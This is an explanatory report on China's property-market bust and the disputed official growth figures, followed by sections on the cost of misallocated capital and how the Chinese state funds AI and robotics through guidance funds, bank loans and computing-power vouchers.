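# Would a Chinese economic slowdown change global AI investment and competition?

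## What went wrong in China's property market, and how severe is the slowdown?

For about two decades, until 2021, homebuilding drove much of the growth in China's economy, the world's second largest. Since then, home sales, construction and prices have fallen, large developers have defaulted on their debts, and economic growth has slowed even on the official figures. Over the same period, China has become the main rival of the United States in artificial intelligence, and its government spends heavily on AI, computing power and robots. The slowdown could take money away from that effort or push more into it, depending partly on what kind of slowdown it is. That in turn depends on how the property boom worked and why it collapsed.

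### How the boom worked

China's property boom began with local governments' reliance on land sales. The state owns all urban land, and local governments sell developers the right to use it, for 70 years in the case of housing. A 1994 tax reform gave the central government a larger share of revenue but left local governments with most of the spending on schools, roads and hospitals. They filled much of the gap by selling land. This reliance, which economists call land finance, gave city officials a direct interest in high land prices, and therefore in high home prices.

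Developers bought land largely with borrowed money, then raised more through presales, selling flats they had not yet built. The buyer pays the whole price early, using savings for the deposit and a mortgage for the rest, and starts repaying the bank during construction. A presale is in effect an interest-free loan from a household to a developer. Developers were supposed to keep this money in a supervised account and draw on it as work progressed, but local supervision was often loose and many firms spent it on more land. While sales grow, money from this year's buyers pays for finishing last year's flats, but when sales fall, the money to finish them runs out.

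Local governments borrowed against the same land. Until 2015 the law barred most of them from issuing debt in their own name, so they set up companies called local government financing vehicles, gave them land as capital, and had them borrow to build roads, metro lines and industrial parks, which kept the debt off the official budget. *Rethinking China's Growth* (2023), by Kenneth Rogoff of Harvard and Yuanchen Yang of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), cites IMF estimates that put the vehicles' debt above 50% of GDP, and adds that their combined income barely covers the interest.

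Households supplied the demand, buying flats, often second and third ones, because deposits paid little, the stock market was erratic and capital controls kept most savings at home. Housing came to make up roughly 70% of household wealth, according to *When Real Estate Stops Driving Growth* (Rogoff and Yang, 2026). By 2018 a typical home in Beijing, Shanghai or Shenzhen cost more than 40 years of a typical household's disposable income, against 22 years in London and 12 in New York, according to *Peak China Housing?* (Rogoff and Yang, 2020). Rogoff and Yang allowed that those ratios might make sense if incomes kept rising very fast, but gave an ageing population, a narrowing technological gap with the West and falling returns on investment as reasons to doubt that they would.

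The same work contains the best-known estimate of the sector's size, 29% of GDP. Rogoff and Yang used an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other, to include the steel, cement and machinery that go into buildings. The estimate fell to 24% after they allowed for the external sector. The Economist's *Measuring the universe's most important sector* objected that, in an economy that built a single house, this method would count the steel once, the iron ore twice and the construction work not at all. Yang replied that in China's case the omission and the double counting roughly cancelled out.

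In their 2023 paper, Rogoff and Yang added up the value created in construction, property services and the industries that supply them. The total for 2021 was 22% of GDP, or a little over 24% with imported materials. Adding infrastructure brought it to about 31%, while the comparable American share has averaged 19%. Builders and property services themselves accounted for only about 12%. For property alone, "more than a fifth" is therefore a safer figure than 29%, though a fifth of GDP is still a very large share for other industries to replace.

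Much of the construction was in the wrong places. Floor space per person rose from 36 square metres in 2011 to almost 49 in 2021, matching or exceeding the levels in France and Britain, which are far richer. The largest share of new construction was in smaller, poorer cities, which Rogoff and Yang call "tier 3". Incomes there did not keep up with those in the big cities, and people had begun to leave. Rogoff and Yang also found that, across cities, additional property investment brought less growth where the stock of property was already large.

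### The borrowing limits of 2020

In August 2020 the central bank and the housing ministry set three limits on large developers, which the press called the "three red lines". Liabilities, excluding money from presales, could not exceed 70% of assets. Net debt could not exceed equity. Cash had to cover short-term debt. A developer that met all three limits could increase its interest-bearing debt by up to 15% a year. Each breach lowered that cap by five percentage points, so a developer that breached all three could not add to its debt. Firms had until the middle of 2023 to comply.

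The limits were meant to reduce developers' debt slowly, but the weakest firms needed new loans to repay old ones, and every lender could now use the limits to identify those firms. Banks, whose own property lending was capped from January 2021, grew reluctant to refinance them. Developers cut prices to raise money from presales, the one large source of funds that the first limit didn't count. Evergrande, one of the biggest developers, then began to miss payments and defaulted in December 2021.

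Buyers then stopped paying in advance for flats they feared developers would never finish. Local governments locked presale accounts so that the money would go towards completing the project buyers had paid for, which protected some buyers but left the parent company unable to pay for anything else. More sites stopped work, and in the summer of 2022 buyers of unfinished flats in dozens of cities refused to pay their mortgages. Firms that could perhaps have paid down their debts over several years ran out of cash in months, and falling sales and prices then made many of them insolvent as well.

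Newsday in December 2025 described the downturn as following a crackdown on borrowing that triggered a debt crisis. Rogoff and Yang (2026), in *A Tale of Two Countries*, grant that tightening may have triggered the downturn but see deeper imbalances behind it. Their data on nearly 300 cities support this view, since each extra percentage point of growth in housing investment before 2018 predicts a later fall in house prices about half a point larger. A credit squeeze alone would not obviously produce that pattern, but the most indebted developers were also active in overbuilt cities, so the two explanations overlap.

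Beijing has since relaxed lending rules and supported buyers, but the market has not recovered. At the end of 2025, the developer Vanke, whose largest shareholder is a state-owned company, asked its bondholders to wait for their money, according to Oman Observer's *Historic shift underway in China's economy* (2025), reprinted from The New York Times.

### The economy in late 2026

China's official GDP growth slowed from 5.0% in the first quarter of 2026 to 4.3% in the second (Axios, *The global stakes of China's slowdown*, 2026), the weakest rate in more than three years (AsiaOne, *Tech boom powers China's factories but economic imbalances deepen as consumption slows*, 2026). Growth recovered to 4.5% in the third quarter and was 4.6% over the first nine months (Xinhua, *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3*, 2026). The government's target for the year is 4.5 to 5.0%.

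The monthly figures are much less even. The October figures come from AsiaOne's *China's economy falters as factory output, retail sales undershoot expectations* (2026). Fixed-asset investment in the table is China's monthly measure of spending on buildings, equipment and infrastructure.

| Change on a year earlier, 2026 | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail sales | +0.6% | +0.4% | +1.1% | +0.4% |
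| Industrial output | +4.5% | +5.2% | +5.5% | +4.8% |
| Fixed-asset investment, year to date | nearly −7% | −7.2% | −7.2% | −8.1% |
| Property investment, year to date | −19% | −19.9% | n/a | −21.6% |

Yicai Global's *Consumption, Investment Weakness Hasn’t Altered China’s Positive Economic Outlook* (2026) attributed the weak October sales to a change in the date of the Mid-Autumn Festival. That can explain a dip between September and October, but not the equally poor sales in July and August.

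Exports have kept the total up. They rose 35.2% in October, to $412.3 billion, and Hürriyet Daily News' *China says 2026 trade surplus surpassed $1 tn in October* (2026) linked the surge partly to foreign demand for chips, servers and networking equipment for AI. The boom is smaller than it looks because chip prices have risen, so part of the increase is in value rather than volume, as an analyst told Xinhua for *China's foreign trade growth picks up pace on stellar imports* (2026). Imports, which are subtracted from exports in GDP, also grew faster than exports over the first ten months, by 23.6% compared with 17.6%, measured in yuan.

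House prices are still falling, though more slowly. New-home prices in 70 cities were 2.4% lower in October than a year before, the 40th month of decline in a row, according to a Reuters calculation reported in Now財經台's *10月70城樓價跌幅11個月最小* (2026). The fall was 0.1% in the four largest cities, 2% in the second tier and 3.6% in the third, according to Xinhua's *Major Chinese cities continue to see narrowed home price declines in October* (2026), which also reported an eighth monthly drop in the stock of unsold new homes. Resale prices look worse. In a private index of 100 cities, they fell 5.48% between January and November, while new-home prices rose 1.49%, according to 庞's *前11月中国百城新房价格累计小涨 二手房价下跌* (2026). Resale prices are the better guide to what a family's flat would sell for, because the mix of new projects has shifted towards better ones in the core cities. By the end of 2025, prices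 had dropped by 20% or more from their peak, according to Newsday.

The first November figures fit the earlier pattern. Sales of new homes in 50 large cities were 11.9% lower by floor area than a year earlier, and analysts quoted by 陈 (2026), in *前11月百强房企销售总额降幅收窄*, thought the market was still bottoming out. The official purchasing managers' index for manufacturing was 49.4, and a reading below 50 means contraction. The index for high-tech manufacturing was 50.9, its 22nd consecutive month of expansion (Xinhua, *China's manufacturing PMI edges up as production returns to expansion*, 2026).

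### How fast is China really growing?

It is odd for an economy to grow by 4.6% while fixed-asset investment falls by 8%, and the figures already looked odd before 2026. Official growth in the first three quarters of 2025 was 5.2%, but Rhodium Group, a New York research firm, estimated 2.5 to 3.0% for the year in *China's Economy* (2025). Capital Economics, a consultancy, forecast 3 to 3.5%.

Rhodium estimates GDP growth by adding up the contributions of its components. It estimates that net exports added 1.7 percentage points to growth in 2025 and that household consumption added another 1.7, compared with the roughly 2 points implied by the official survey. Government consumption added roughly 0.4 points, half of what the official accounts imply. These contributions sum to 3.8 points, so if total growth was 2.5 to 3.0 percent, investment must have subtracted about one point. In the official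 accounts, investment added 0.9 points in the third quarter. Most of the disagreement over Chinese growth is therefore about investment.

Rhodium Group cites several measures that do not depend on the GDP accounts as evidence of a real fall in investment. Fixed-asset investment was 11% lower between July and November 2025 than a year earlier. Bank lending in yuan grew by 6.3%, a record low. Housing starts were more than 75% below their early-2021 peak. By Rhodium's count, prices across the economy had been falling for ten quarters, which no country on record has combined with 5% real growth.

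Defenders of the official GDP figure argue that GDP and fixed-asset investment measure different things. Fixed-asset investment includes purchases of land and second-hand equipment, which GDP leaves out because they create nothing new, and local officials have long had reasons to exaggerate it. Goldman Sachs called most of the 2025 decline in investment "a statistical correction of previously overreported data" and did not expect it to weigh on growth, according to Oman Observer. Rhodium accepts that the definitions differ but doubts that the difference is big enough to explain the gap. The statistics bureau has blamed a harsh external environment and fierce competition at home, which would explain why investment fell but not why the fall is missing from GDP.

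Goldman and Rhodium both think the earlier investment figures were too high, so they disagree less than they seem to. If Goldman is right, some of the investment that disappeared from the figures in 2025 had never taken place in 2022, 2023 or 2024. That would reconcile the official growth rate for 2025 with the reported fall in investment, but the official level of output would still be too high unless the GDP accounts had excluded the invented spending from the start. Rhodium thinks they included it, and estimates that real GDP in 2025 was about 11% below the official level.

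Rhodium's argument from deflation has since weakened. Output in the first three quarters of 2026 was 107.11 trillion yuan, 5.7 trillion more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua. If both figures are in current prices, output rose about 5.6%, compared with 4.6% after inflation, which means prices across the economy rose by around 1%. Deflation is therefore no longer a reason to doubt the official growth rate, at least for those months. The gap between falling fixed-asset investment and growing GDP remains, however. The official rate is probably too high, quite possibly by a percentage point or more, but outsiders can't observe how far investment really fell, so precise corrections to the rate should be treated with as much caution as the rate itself.

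### Slump, slower trend or financial crisis?

"China's slowdown" may mean a cyclical slump, a lasting fall in trend growth or a financial crisis. These have different causes and leave a government with different amounts of money.

In a cyclical slump, households and firms spend less than the economy could produce, and stimulus can close the gap. China has many of the symptoms. Retail sales are barely growing, factories are running further below capacity, and families have been paying off mortgages early instead of spending. Rogoff and Yang estimate that a 10% fall in house prices lowers consumption by 1.5 to 2.3%, and that the fall so far has reduced consumption by an amount equal to 2 to 4% of GDP. Pessimism about housing more than doubles the effect. Some of this should reverse. Rhodium Group, which is not usually optimistic about China, thinks construction has already dropped below what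 the country needs in the long run. But Beijing has not tried very hard to speed up growth, and Macquarie bank analysts quoted by AsiaOne expect it to keep doing "just enough" to meet its growth target.

Stimulus can do little about a fall in trend growth, because the economy's capacity is expanding more slowly. Official growth had already fallen from an average of 8.9% a year between 1980 and 2012 to 6.4% between 2012 and 2019, before the bust. Overbuilding adds to the slowdown, because surplus flats in a shrinking city last for decades and can't be converted to other uses. Rogoff and Yang find the same pattern in Japan after 1990, where the prefectures that had built most grew least. Their *Peak China Housing* (2020) calculates that the adjustment could reduce the level of output by 5 to 10% over a period of years, which is one to two points of growth a year if spread over five years. That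 loss ends once the adjustment is over, but the population continues to age and capital continues to flow to weak uses.

China has had a wave of defaults by developers but no general banking collapse of the kind that cuts off credit to sound borrowers as well as bad ones. The state owns the largest banks and can decide who bears the losses and when. By late 2026, banks had approved more than 8.4 trillion yuan of loans for housing projects on an official "white list", according to 陈. The drawback is that bad debts linger. Spending by local governments rose only 0.6% in the first eleven months of 2025, against 6.2% for the central government, and Rhodium Group says many of them are putting debt management ahead of building. AsiaOne reported that new bank lending contracted by a record amount in July 2026, though weak demand for loans seems a likelier cause than banks' reluctance to lend.

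The evidence fits a lasting fall in China's trend growth and a cyclical slump, but so far no financial crisis. Beijing can still borrow and spend during a slump, whereas slower trend growth erodes tax revenue year after year. A financial crisis could cut off credit to both strong and weak firms within weeks.

The slowdown matters for AI because AI needs capital, chips, electricity and skilled people, and because Beijing has named it as a source of the growth that property used to provide. Axios pointed out that Beijing's aims conflict, since reviving the economy means getting households to spend more, while competing with the United States in AI means putting still more into production.

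## What is misallocation, and how much does it cost China?

China's trend growth has fallen partly because capital has gone to less productive uses, such as flats in shrinking cities. Economists call this misallocation, which occurs when capital, labour or land is used where it produces less than it would elsewhere. Misallocation lowers total factor productivity (TFP), the output per unit of combined labour and capital.

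### Two firms with the same capital

Suppose two firms have 100 million yuan of capital each. Firm A has political connections and produces 20 million yuan of output a year. Firm B has none and produces 40 million. In both firms, output rises with the square root of capital, so each extra yuan adds less than the one before. One more yuan of capital would add 0.10 yuan of yearly output at A and 0.20 at B. This extra output is called the marginal product of capital. A firm borrows until its last yuan earns just enough to pay the interest, so both firms would stop at 100 million yuan if a state bank lent to A at 10% while B had to borrow elsewhere at 20%.

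Moving a million yuan of capital from A to B reduces A's output by about 100,000 yuan and raises B's by about 200,000. The gap between the loss and the gain narrows as more capital moves, and closes when A has 40 million and B has 160 million. Total output is then about 63.2 million yuan instead of 60 million, a gain of 5% from the same capital. Moving all the capital to B would reduce total output to 56.6 million. Misallocation is hard to see from outside because, as in this example, A need not be idle or losing money.

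### Measuring it from company accounts

Company accounts record revenue but not marginal products. In the example, B earns twice as much revenue as A per yuan of capital, just as its marginal product is twice as high. Hsieh and Klenow (2009), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, built the standard method on this relationship. They calculated each firm's revenue productivity, which is its revenue divided by a weighted combination of its capital and its wage bill.

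In their model, firms in the same industry should all have the same revenue productivity if nothing distorts their choices. A more efficient firm attracts more capital and labour, produces more, and has to lower its price to sell the extra output, until it earns no more per unit of input than its rivals. A firm with unusually high revenue productivity must therefore face some barrier, such as expensive credit, that keeps it too small. One with unusually low revenue productivity probably receives help that keeps it too large. If productivity and revenue productivity follow a joint log-normal distribution, the loss to an industry takes a simple form:

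log TFP = log TFP* − (σ/2) × variance of log revenue productivity

Here TFP* is the productivity the industry would reach if marginal products were equal across firms, and σ measures how readily buyers switch between firms' products. The loss is proportional to the variance, so doubling the spread between firms quadruples the loss.

Hsieh and Klenow applied this to Chinese surveys from 1998 to 2005, which covered all state-owned industrial firms and private ones with revenue above 5 million yuan. They found that reducing China's spread to the American level would raise manufacturing TFP by 30 to 50%. They used the American level as the benchmark rather than perfect efficiency because even American factories show some spread. Larger firms tended to have higher marginal products, which suggests that they should have grown at the expense of smaller ones. Klenow (2022) puts American manufacturing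 TFP in 1998 at 2.3 times China's and attributes roughly half of that gap to misallocation.

These estimates describe China's economy more than twenty years ago, when state firms were closing or restructuring on a large scale. Hsieh and Klenow estimate that shrinking distortions may already have added 2% a year to manufacturing TFP between 1998 and 2005. Their method compares firms only within narrow industries, so it misses capital that went to the wrong industry, such as money spent on surplus flats that could have bought machinery.

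### What industrial policy costs

A more recent IMF study, *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), looks at one cause of misallocation, industrial policy, or state support for chosen industries. It uses listed firms' financial reports and the land registry to estimate how much cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land cost the state. It puts the cost of supporting favoured industries, including both private and state-owned firms, at about 4% of GDP a year, with tax benefits making up a growing share.

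Such support averages about 1.5% of GDP in the European Union, according to *IMF urges China to make more forceful efforts to boost domestic demand* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. The comparison may slightly exaggerate the difference, because in the IMF's international figures China's total explicitly includes land subsidies, while the other countries' totals cover grants, tax breaks and financial instruments (Aiyar, Balima and colleagues, 2025, in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*).

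The 4% is a transfer from taxpayers to firms, not lost output. The economy loses only to the extent that the money changes what firms do. To estimate that loss, Garcia-Macia and colleagues fitted a structural model, a set of equations for how firms choose their inputs and output, to a broad sample of Chinese firms. They found that subsidies tended to make firms produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers made them produce too little. Together these distortions lowered TFP across the economy by about 1.2%.

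The IMF estimates the loss in GDP at 2%, according to BOFIT. This is compatible with a 1.2% loss in total factor productivity (TFP), because a less productive economy earns less on its capital and so accumulates less of it. In a basic growth model, the GDP loss equals the TFP loss divided by one minus capital's share of income. If that share is 40%, the GDP loss is 1.2% / 0.6, or 2%.

The IMF economists' 1.2% loss is much smaller than Hsieh and Klenow's 30 to 50% because it includes only the part they could link to industrial policy, while Hsieh and Klenow measured the whole spread between manufacturers, whatever its cause. *Policy and Misallocation* (Chen, Herrera and Lugauer, 2022) provides separate evidence for that link. It compared Chinese industries that the government had targeted for support with others, before and after the policies began, and found that the spread of revenue productivity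 widened in the targeted ones.

In February 2026, the IMF advised China to halve this support, from 4% of GDP to about 2%. Its China chief said that industrial policy had enabled innovation in technology but that "overall the impact on the economy has been negative" (Rao, 2026, *IMF urges China to halve industrial subsidies*). The IMF also wants China to make bankruptcy easier for unprofitable firms and to spend more on the social safety net. If losses grow with the square of the distortions, as in Hsieh and Klenow's formula, halving every distortion would remove about three-quarters of the loss. In practice, the gain would depend on which subsidies Beijing cut, and local governments are often keenest to protect the weakest firms.

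### How a property boom diverts capital

The IMF's estimate does not cover property, where much of China's capital went. Rising land prices can help firms outside the property industry by letting them borrow more against the land they own, but can also harm them in two ways. Chen, Liu and colleagues traced these harms in *Real Estate Boom and Misallocation of Capital in China* by matching land sales in 330 cities between 2000 and 2015 to the manufacturing and service companies listed on China's stock markets.

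Land worked as collateral for the sampled firms. When the value of a firm's land rose by one yuan, the firm invested about 0.12 yuan more, twice the American figure. But much of the extra money went into more land. Local governments decide what each plot is for, and a manufacturer can't build a factory on a plot meant for shops or flats. Firms bought such plots because commercial and residential land prices rose roughly tenfold over the period, while industrial land prices less than quadrupled. From 2010 to 2015, these purchases made up between a third and nearly half of the sampled firms' investment. Firms whose land gained most in value shifted spending away from their own business and applied for fewer patents.

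In cities where land prices rose faster, bank branches made more loans against property and fewer without collateral, so firms that owned no land invested less. Chen and colleagues add that landowning firms were more often state-owned and less efficient, so the boom gave more credit to firms that used it less well.

A policy experiment suggests that land prices affect firms' investment and patenting, and don't simply reflect a city's changing prospects. In 2010 and 2011, 46 cities restricted how many homes a household could buy, and prices for commercial and residential land fell there relative to other cities. Landowning firms in those cities then bought less of that land, invested more in their own business and filed about 8% more successful patent applications. Firms without land raised their investment by more than a third of its usual level and their patents by about 16%.

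The direction of these effects is better established than their size. In their 2017 version, Chen and colleagues estimated that a doubling of land prices lowered TFP by 26 percentage points. The summary of the later draft gives a loss of 2.1 to 3.8 points, and figures elsewhere in that draft don't agree with either estimate. *Is There Evidence of a Real Estate Collateral Channel Effect* (Wu, Gyourko and Deng, 2013) studied 35 large cities and found no collateral effect, perhaps because the state-owned firms that dominate the stock market can borrow without collateral. Chen and colleagues reply that their data cover many more cities and distinguish between types of land.

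The evidence on smaller firms is more consistent. To isolate the effect of house prices, Harald Hau and Difei Ouyang used differences in how much land Chinese cities released for housing, which affect house prices but have little to do with the prospects of local factories. Where scarce land pushed prices up, small manufacturers paid more for credit, invested less, had slower productivity growth and closed more often, according to *When Housing Prices Rise, Firms Struggle* (2025), a summary from the University of Geneva's economics school (GSEM). The boom also drew productive managers from manufacturing into real estate. *Misallocation of Managerial Talent in China's Housing Boom* (Shi, 2019) estimates that manufacturing TFP would have grown 0.5% a year faster if they had stayed.

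### Why a bust does not simply release the capital

The property bust may not return the credit that the boom took from other industries. Credit did return in the 46 cities, but they only cooled a boom, at a time when most borrowers could still repay. The fall in prices since 2021 has left many firms with collateral worth less than before and many banks with loans that developers can't repay.

A bank in that position has a reason to avoid admitting the loss. Suppose it has lent 100 million yuan to a developer whose assets would now sell for 40 million. If the bank forces a sale, it must record a loss of 60 million, which reduces its capital and therefore how much it can lend. If it extends the loan, and perhaps lends the developer enough to pay the interest, its accounts still show 100 million. The developer then keeps land, staff and credit that other firms could use better. In the two-firm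 example, firm A never shrinks, so firm B has to wait for A's resources. Economists often blame this practice for part of Japan's long stagnation after 1990.

The IMF advises China to recognise losses promptly to address this problem. BOFIT notes that bank profits are still falling, especially at smaller regional banks, as more firms struggle to service their debts. Those smaller banks therefore have less room to absorb write-offs. Some loans to troubled developers are still worthwhile. Finishing a nearly complete block of flats can create far more value than it costs, even if the developer should close. The cost of keeping failing borrowers alive is hard to estimate, because a loan looks sound in a bank's accounts once the bank has extended its repayment deadline.

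### How far to trust the estimates

Some of the spread that Hsieh and Klenow measured may not be misallocation. A firm can appear to earn a high return on capital because it under-reports that capital, because it has little competition and can charge a high markup, or because it is growing fast and has not yet had time to expand its factory. Comparing China with the United States removes these effects only if they are about equally large in both countries, and Chinese accounts in 1998 may well have contained more errors than American ones. But Klenow notes that much of the spread persists from year to year, which random reporting errors and temporary delays would not produce, though lasting differences in markups could. The 30 to 50% estimate is best read as an upper range for that period.

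Defenders of industrial policy rely heavily on the objection that the IMF's estimate overstates the cost. A model that compares marginal products at one moment counts support for a young industry as waste if the same capital would earn more elsewhere today. But some industries become more efficient the more they produce, and their knowledge may spread to suppliers and customers. Aiyar and colleagues show in a model that support for such industries can help a country catch up with the leaders, though consumers pay higher prices in the meantime. Success depends on how fast firms learn, how far behind they start and how large their market is. In the data, they find that support is associated with better results in the targeted industries, but the gains are small. Support can also lower overall productivity by drawing workers and capital away from other productive industries.

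Economists have to check industry by industry whether these benefits appear, and China's shipyards are the best-studied case. In the early 2000s China built less than a tenth of the world's ships. From 2006 the government treated shipbuilding as a strategic industry, and within a few years China was the largest producer. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, estimate that the support between 2006 and 2013 was worth 624 billion yuan, compared with industry revenue of about 1,360 billion. There are no official figures for the subsidies, so they inferred the amounts from how shipyards' costs changed when the policy began. They then simulated the industry with and without each kind of support.

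The shipbuilding policy raised China's share of the world market by about 42%, but most of the extra production replaced ships that Japan and South Korea would have built. It led 143 shipyards to open instead of 64. Many were small and inefficient, and much of their capacity stood idle in the slump after 2008. Each yuan of subsidy raised Chinese shipbuilders' lifetime profits by only 0.18 yuan. Barwick and colleagues also looked for benefits that a static model would miss. They found no sign that yards learned from the industry's overall growth, and little benefit to other industries such as steel.

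They did find that the extra ships made shipping cheaper. Freight rates fell by about 6%, which raised China's trade by roughly $144 billion a year, while the subsidies averaged $11.3 billion a year. The trade estimate is rough, and a rise in trade isn't an equal gain in income, because the goods cost money to make. Still, if even a small part of the $144 billion were a real gain, the policy would look considerably better. The navy may also have benefited, because the state-owned yards that build commercial ships also build warships.

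The simulations also show how much depends on design:

| Support for shipbuilders | Rise in lifetime profits per yuan of subsidy |
|---|---|
| All subsidies, as carried out | 0.18 |
| Subsidies for new entrants only | 0.32 |
| Subsidies for production only | 0.50 |
| Subsidies for investment only | 0.74 |
| Production and investment, during the 2006–08 boom | 0.38 |
| Production and investment, during the 2009–13 slump | 0.70 |
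| Temporary support for the most efficient firms | 0.75 |

The last row comes from simulations with steady demand, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. Support works better in a slump because it puts idle yards back to work, whereas in a boom it pays for expensive expansion and attracts weak newcomers. Yet the government handed out 90% of the money during the boom. It later listed 56 preferred firms, favouring state-owned yards, but only 31 of them were among the 56 that Barwick and colleagues would have chosen on expected profits. Even the best design in the table returns less than one yuan in profit for each yuan spent, so the policy can only be justified by cheaper trade, naval strength or market share for its own sake.

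### What a loss of 1 to 2% means for growth

A 2% loss in the level of output means that China produces 98 yuan where it could have produced 100, every year until the distortion is removed. It does not mean that growth is two points lower each year. At 4.5% annual growth, output rises by 2% in just over five months. If the loss built up over ten years, it lowered annual growth by about 0.2 points during that time. If reforms removed all of it over five years, they would add about 0.4 points to annual growth in those years and nothing after that.

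On the IMF's estimate, industrial policy therefore explains only a little of the slowdown in China's growth from almost 9% a year before 2012 to under 5% now. Reforming it would also do little by itself to prevent the further slowdown that the IMF expects, to around 3.5% by 2029–30. But the total cost of misallocation is probably well above 2% of output, because that figure leaves out surplus housing and most of the infrastructure that local governments built with borrowed money.

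Misallocation lowers growth year after year only if it keeps getting worse or slows innovation, and both are possible in China. The IMF's *People's Republic of China* (2026) attributes weakening productivity to debt-financed state investment and unwarranted industrial policy. Patenting fell at firms that speculated in land, a cost that comparisons of marginal products don't capture. China has also lost a source of growth. Closing inefficient state firms raised productivity quickly around 2000, and growth slows when such gains run out, even if capital is allocated no worse than before.

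Favoured industries can also be strong even when the economy as a whole loses. Shipbuilding subsidies generated profits worth only 18% of their cost, but they made China the world's largest shipbuilder. A government that mainly wants to build an industry, whether shipbuilding or AI, may accept such losses for as long as it can afford them.

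## How does the Chinese state pay for AI and robotics?

The Chinese state pays for AI and robotics through investment funds, bank loans, vouchers, cheap power and land, government orders, and data centres that state-owned telecom firms build. It has no single budget for this support. Some of these channels depend on local governments' land revenue, which has shrunk with the property market, while others depend on debt that the central government can still issue.

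### Local guidance funds

A government guidance fund is a state-backed fund that invests in firms in industries the government favours, usually alongside private money. A city might provide part of the capital and ask state banks, state-owned companies and private investors for the rest. The fund buys shares in start-ups, directly or through other funds, with the aim of selling them at a profit years later. If a start-up fails, it owes the fund nothing, so the loss falls on the fund's investors, most of which are arms of the state.

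Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, combined two commercial databases of venture deals with China's company registry, which records shareholders. They found 1,863 government funds with total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023. Nearly three-quarters of the money went into other funds rather than firms, so they traced shareholdings through up to four layers and linked more than 90% of the money to companies that make or sell something.

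Government funds invested about $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. AI made up 23% of the government funds' investment and 21% of private funds', so the state favoured AI only slightly more than private investors did. These figures use a very broad definition of AI. Beraja and colleagues searched firms' registered business descriptions for keywords that included "big data", "automation" and "robotics", and 1.4 million firms matched. Much of the $184 billion therefore probably went to firms that have never trained a large model.

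Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds are spread more evenly and are over-represented in poor ones. Government funds also back less proven firms. Before the investment, the firms that private funds chose had written three times as much software, on average, as those that government funds chose. By the end of 2023, the software output of government-backed firms had grown by around 500%, faster than that of privately backed firms. Part of the faster growth is due to a low starting point. For example, a firm that goes from two programs to twelve grows by 500%, while one that goes from six to 24 grows by 300% but adds more programs. Privately backed firms still had the larger total output at the end of 2023.

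More than 4,000 of the AI firms received both government and private investment, and the government invested first in about 71% of them. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had bought into the firm directly, especially if the firm had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues think officials' choices tell private investors which firms fit future policy. Investors may also expect the state to look after a firm it partly owns, and the study can't rule that out. It also can't show that the money caused the growth, because funds pick firms they expect to grow. Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the spending.

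Local and provincial governments set up an average of 238 funds a year between 2013 and 2018, but have set up only 115 a year since 2019. Beraja and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the weaker economy and tighter rules. The government money in these funds comes from taxes and land sales.

### National funds

The central government has meanwhile set up large funds of its own.

| Fund | Announced size | Source of the money |
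|---|---|---|
| Third national chip fund (2024) | 344 billion yuan | Finance ministry, state banks, other state investors |
| National AI fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan | The third chip fund |
| National venture capital guidance fund (2025) | 1 trillion yuan (target) | 100 billion from the central government, the rest from other investors |

The chip fund is almost as large as its two predecessors combined. Those had a mixed record, with some successful chipmakers but also notable failures and corruption scandals, according to Fortune (2024). The finance ministry holds the biggest stake. The six largest state banks proposed to contribute 114 billion yuan together, a third of the total, according to figures in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. As part-owners of the fund, the banks would lose their own capital if the investments failed, without the claim to repayment that a lender has.

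The AI fund is an offshoot of the chip fund, which provided all of the AI fund's 60 billion yuan, zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost. It invests in computing power, algorithms, data and applications. In *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*, Cao (2025) reports that an official who oversees the fund singled out "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

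The venture capital fund also targets robotics, according to the International Federation of Robotics' press release *China to Invest 1 Trillion Yuan in Robotics and High-Tech Industries* (2025). The finance ministry raised the fund's 100 billion yuan by selling very long-term government bonds, The Edge Singapore reported, and taxpayers must repay the bonds whether or not the start-ups succeed. A national company invests in three regional funds, which are to invest in more than 600 smaller funds, and each tier is supposed to attract outside money. At least 70% of the money must go to young firms. A finance ministry official compared the fund to an "angel investor" that absorbs early risks so that others will join in, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025).

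To reach a trillion yuan, the fund needs nine yuan from others, including local governments and state-owned firms, for each yuan of central government money. Spread over the fund's 20 years, a trillion yuan is 50 billion a year, which AI and robotics have to share with biotechnology, quantum computing, aerospace and other industries.

### Bank loans

Banks prefer to lend against land and buildings, and AI start-ups own little of either. Banks have therefore accepted more risk on loans to technology firms, offered them long, cheap loans and shared some of the risk with insurers, according to China Daily's *Funding the tech future* (2026). They did so under official pressure. In 2025, the science ministry, the central bank and six other departments issued a policy on technology finance, according to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026). That August, several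 agencies called on lenders to support advanced manufacturing and only briefly mentioned price wars among too many similar firms, according to *U.S.-China Economic and Trade Relations*, a chapter by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress.

The subsidy in a cheap loan is the interest the borrower saves. If a bank lends 100 million yuan at 2% when the market rate for that borrower is 5%, the subsidy is 3 million yuan a year, but the announced figure would be 100 million. If the borrower defaults, the bank and its insurer take the loss, and the state backs the largest banks as their owner. China Daily reports more than 1.5 trillion yuan of funding for technological innovation within seven months, but this total covers far more than AI and does not list bank loans separately.

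### Vouchers for computing power

Training and running AI models takes a lot of computing power, which most start-ups rent. Many cities pay part of the bill with vouchers. In 2025 Shanghai offered 600 million yuan in vouchers covering up to 30% of the rent, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025). It offered another 300 million yuan to firms that use other companies' models and 100 million for collections of training data. If every computing voucher covered the full 30%, the 600 million yuan would support 2 billion yuan of rentals.

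Other cities have similar schemes. Beijing E-Town (2026), a development zone in the capital, pays up to 65% of what local firms spend on model services through its platform. Qingdao offers "model vouchers" of up to 1 million yuan and also supports makers of humanoid robots, according to China Daily's *Qingdao unveils robust support policies for AI industry* (2025).

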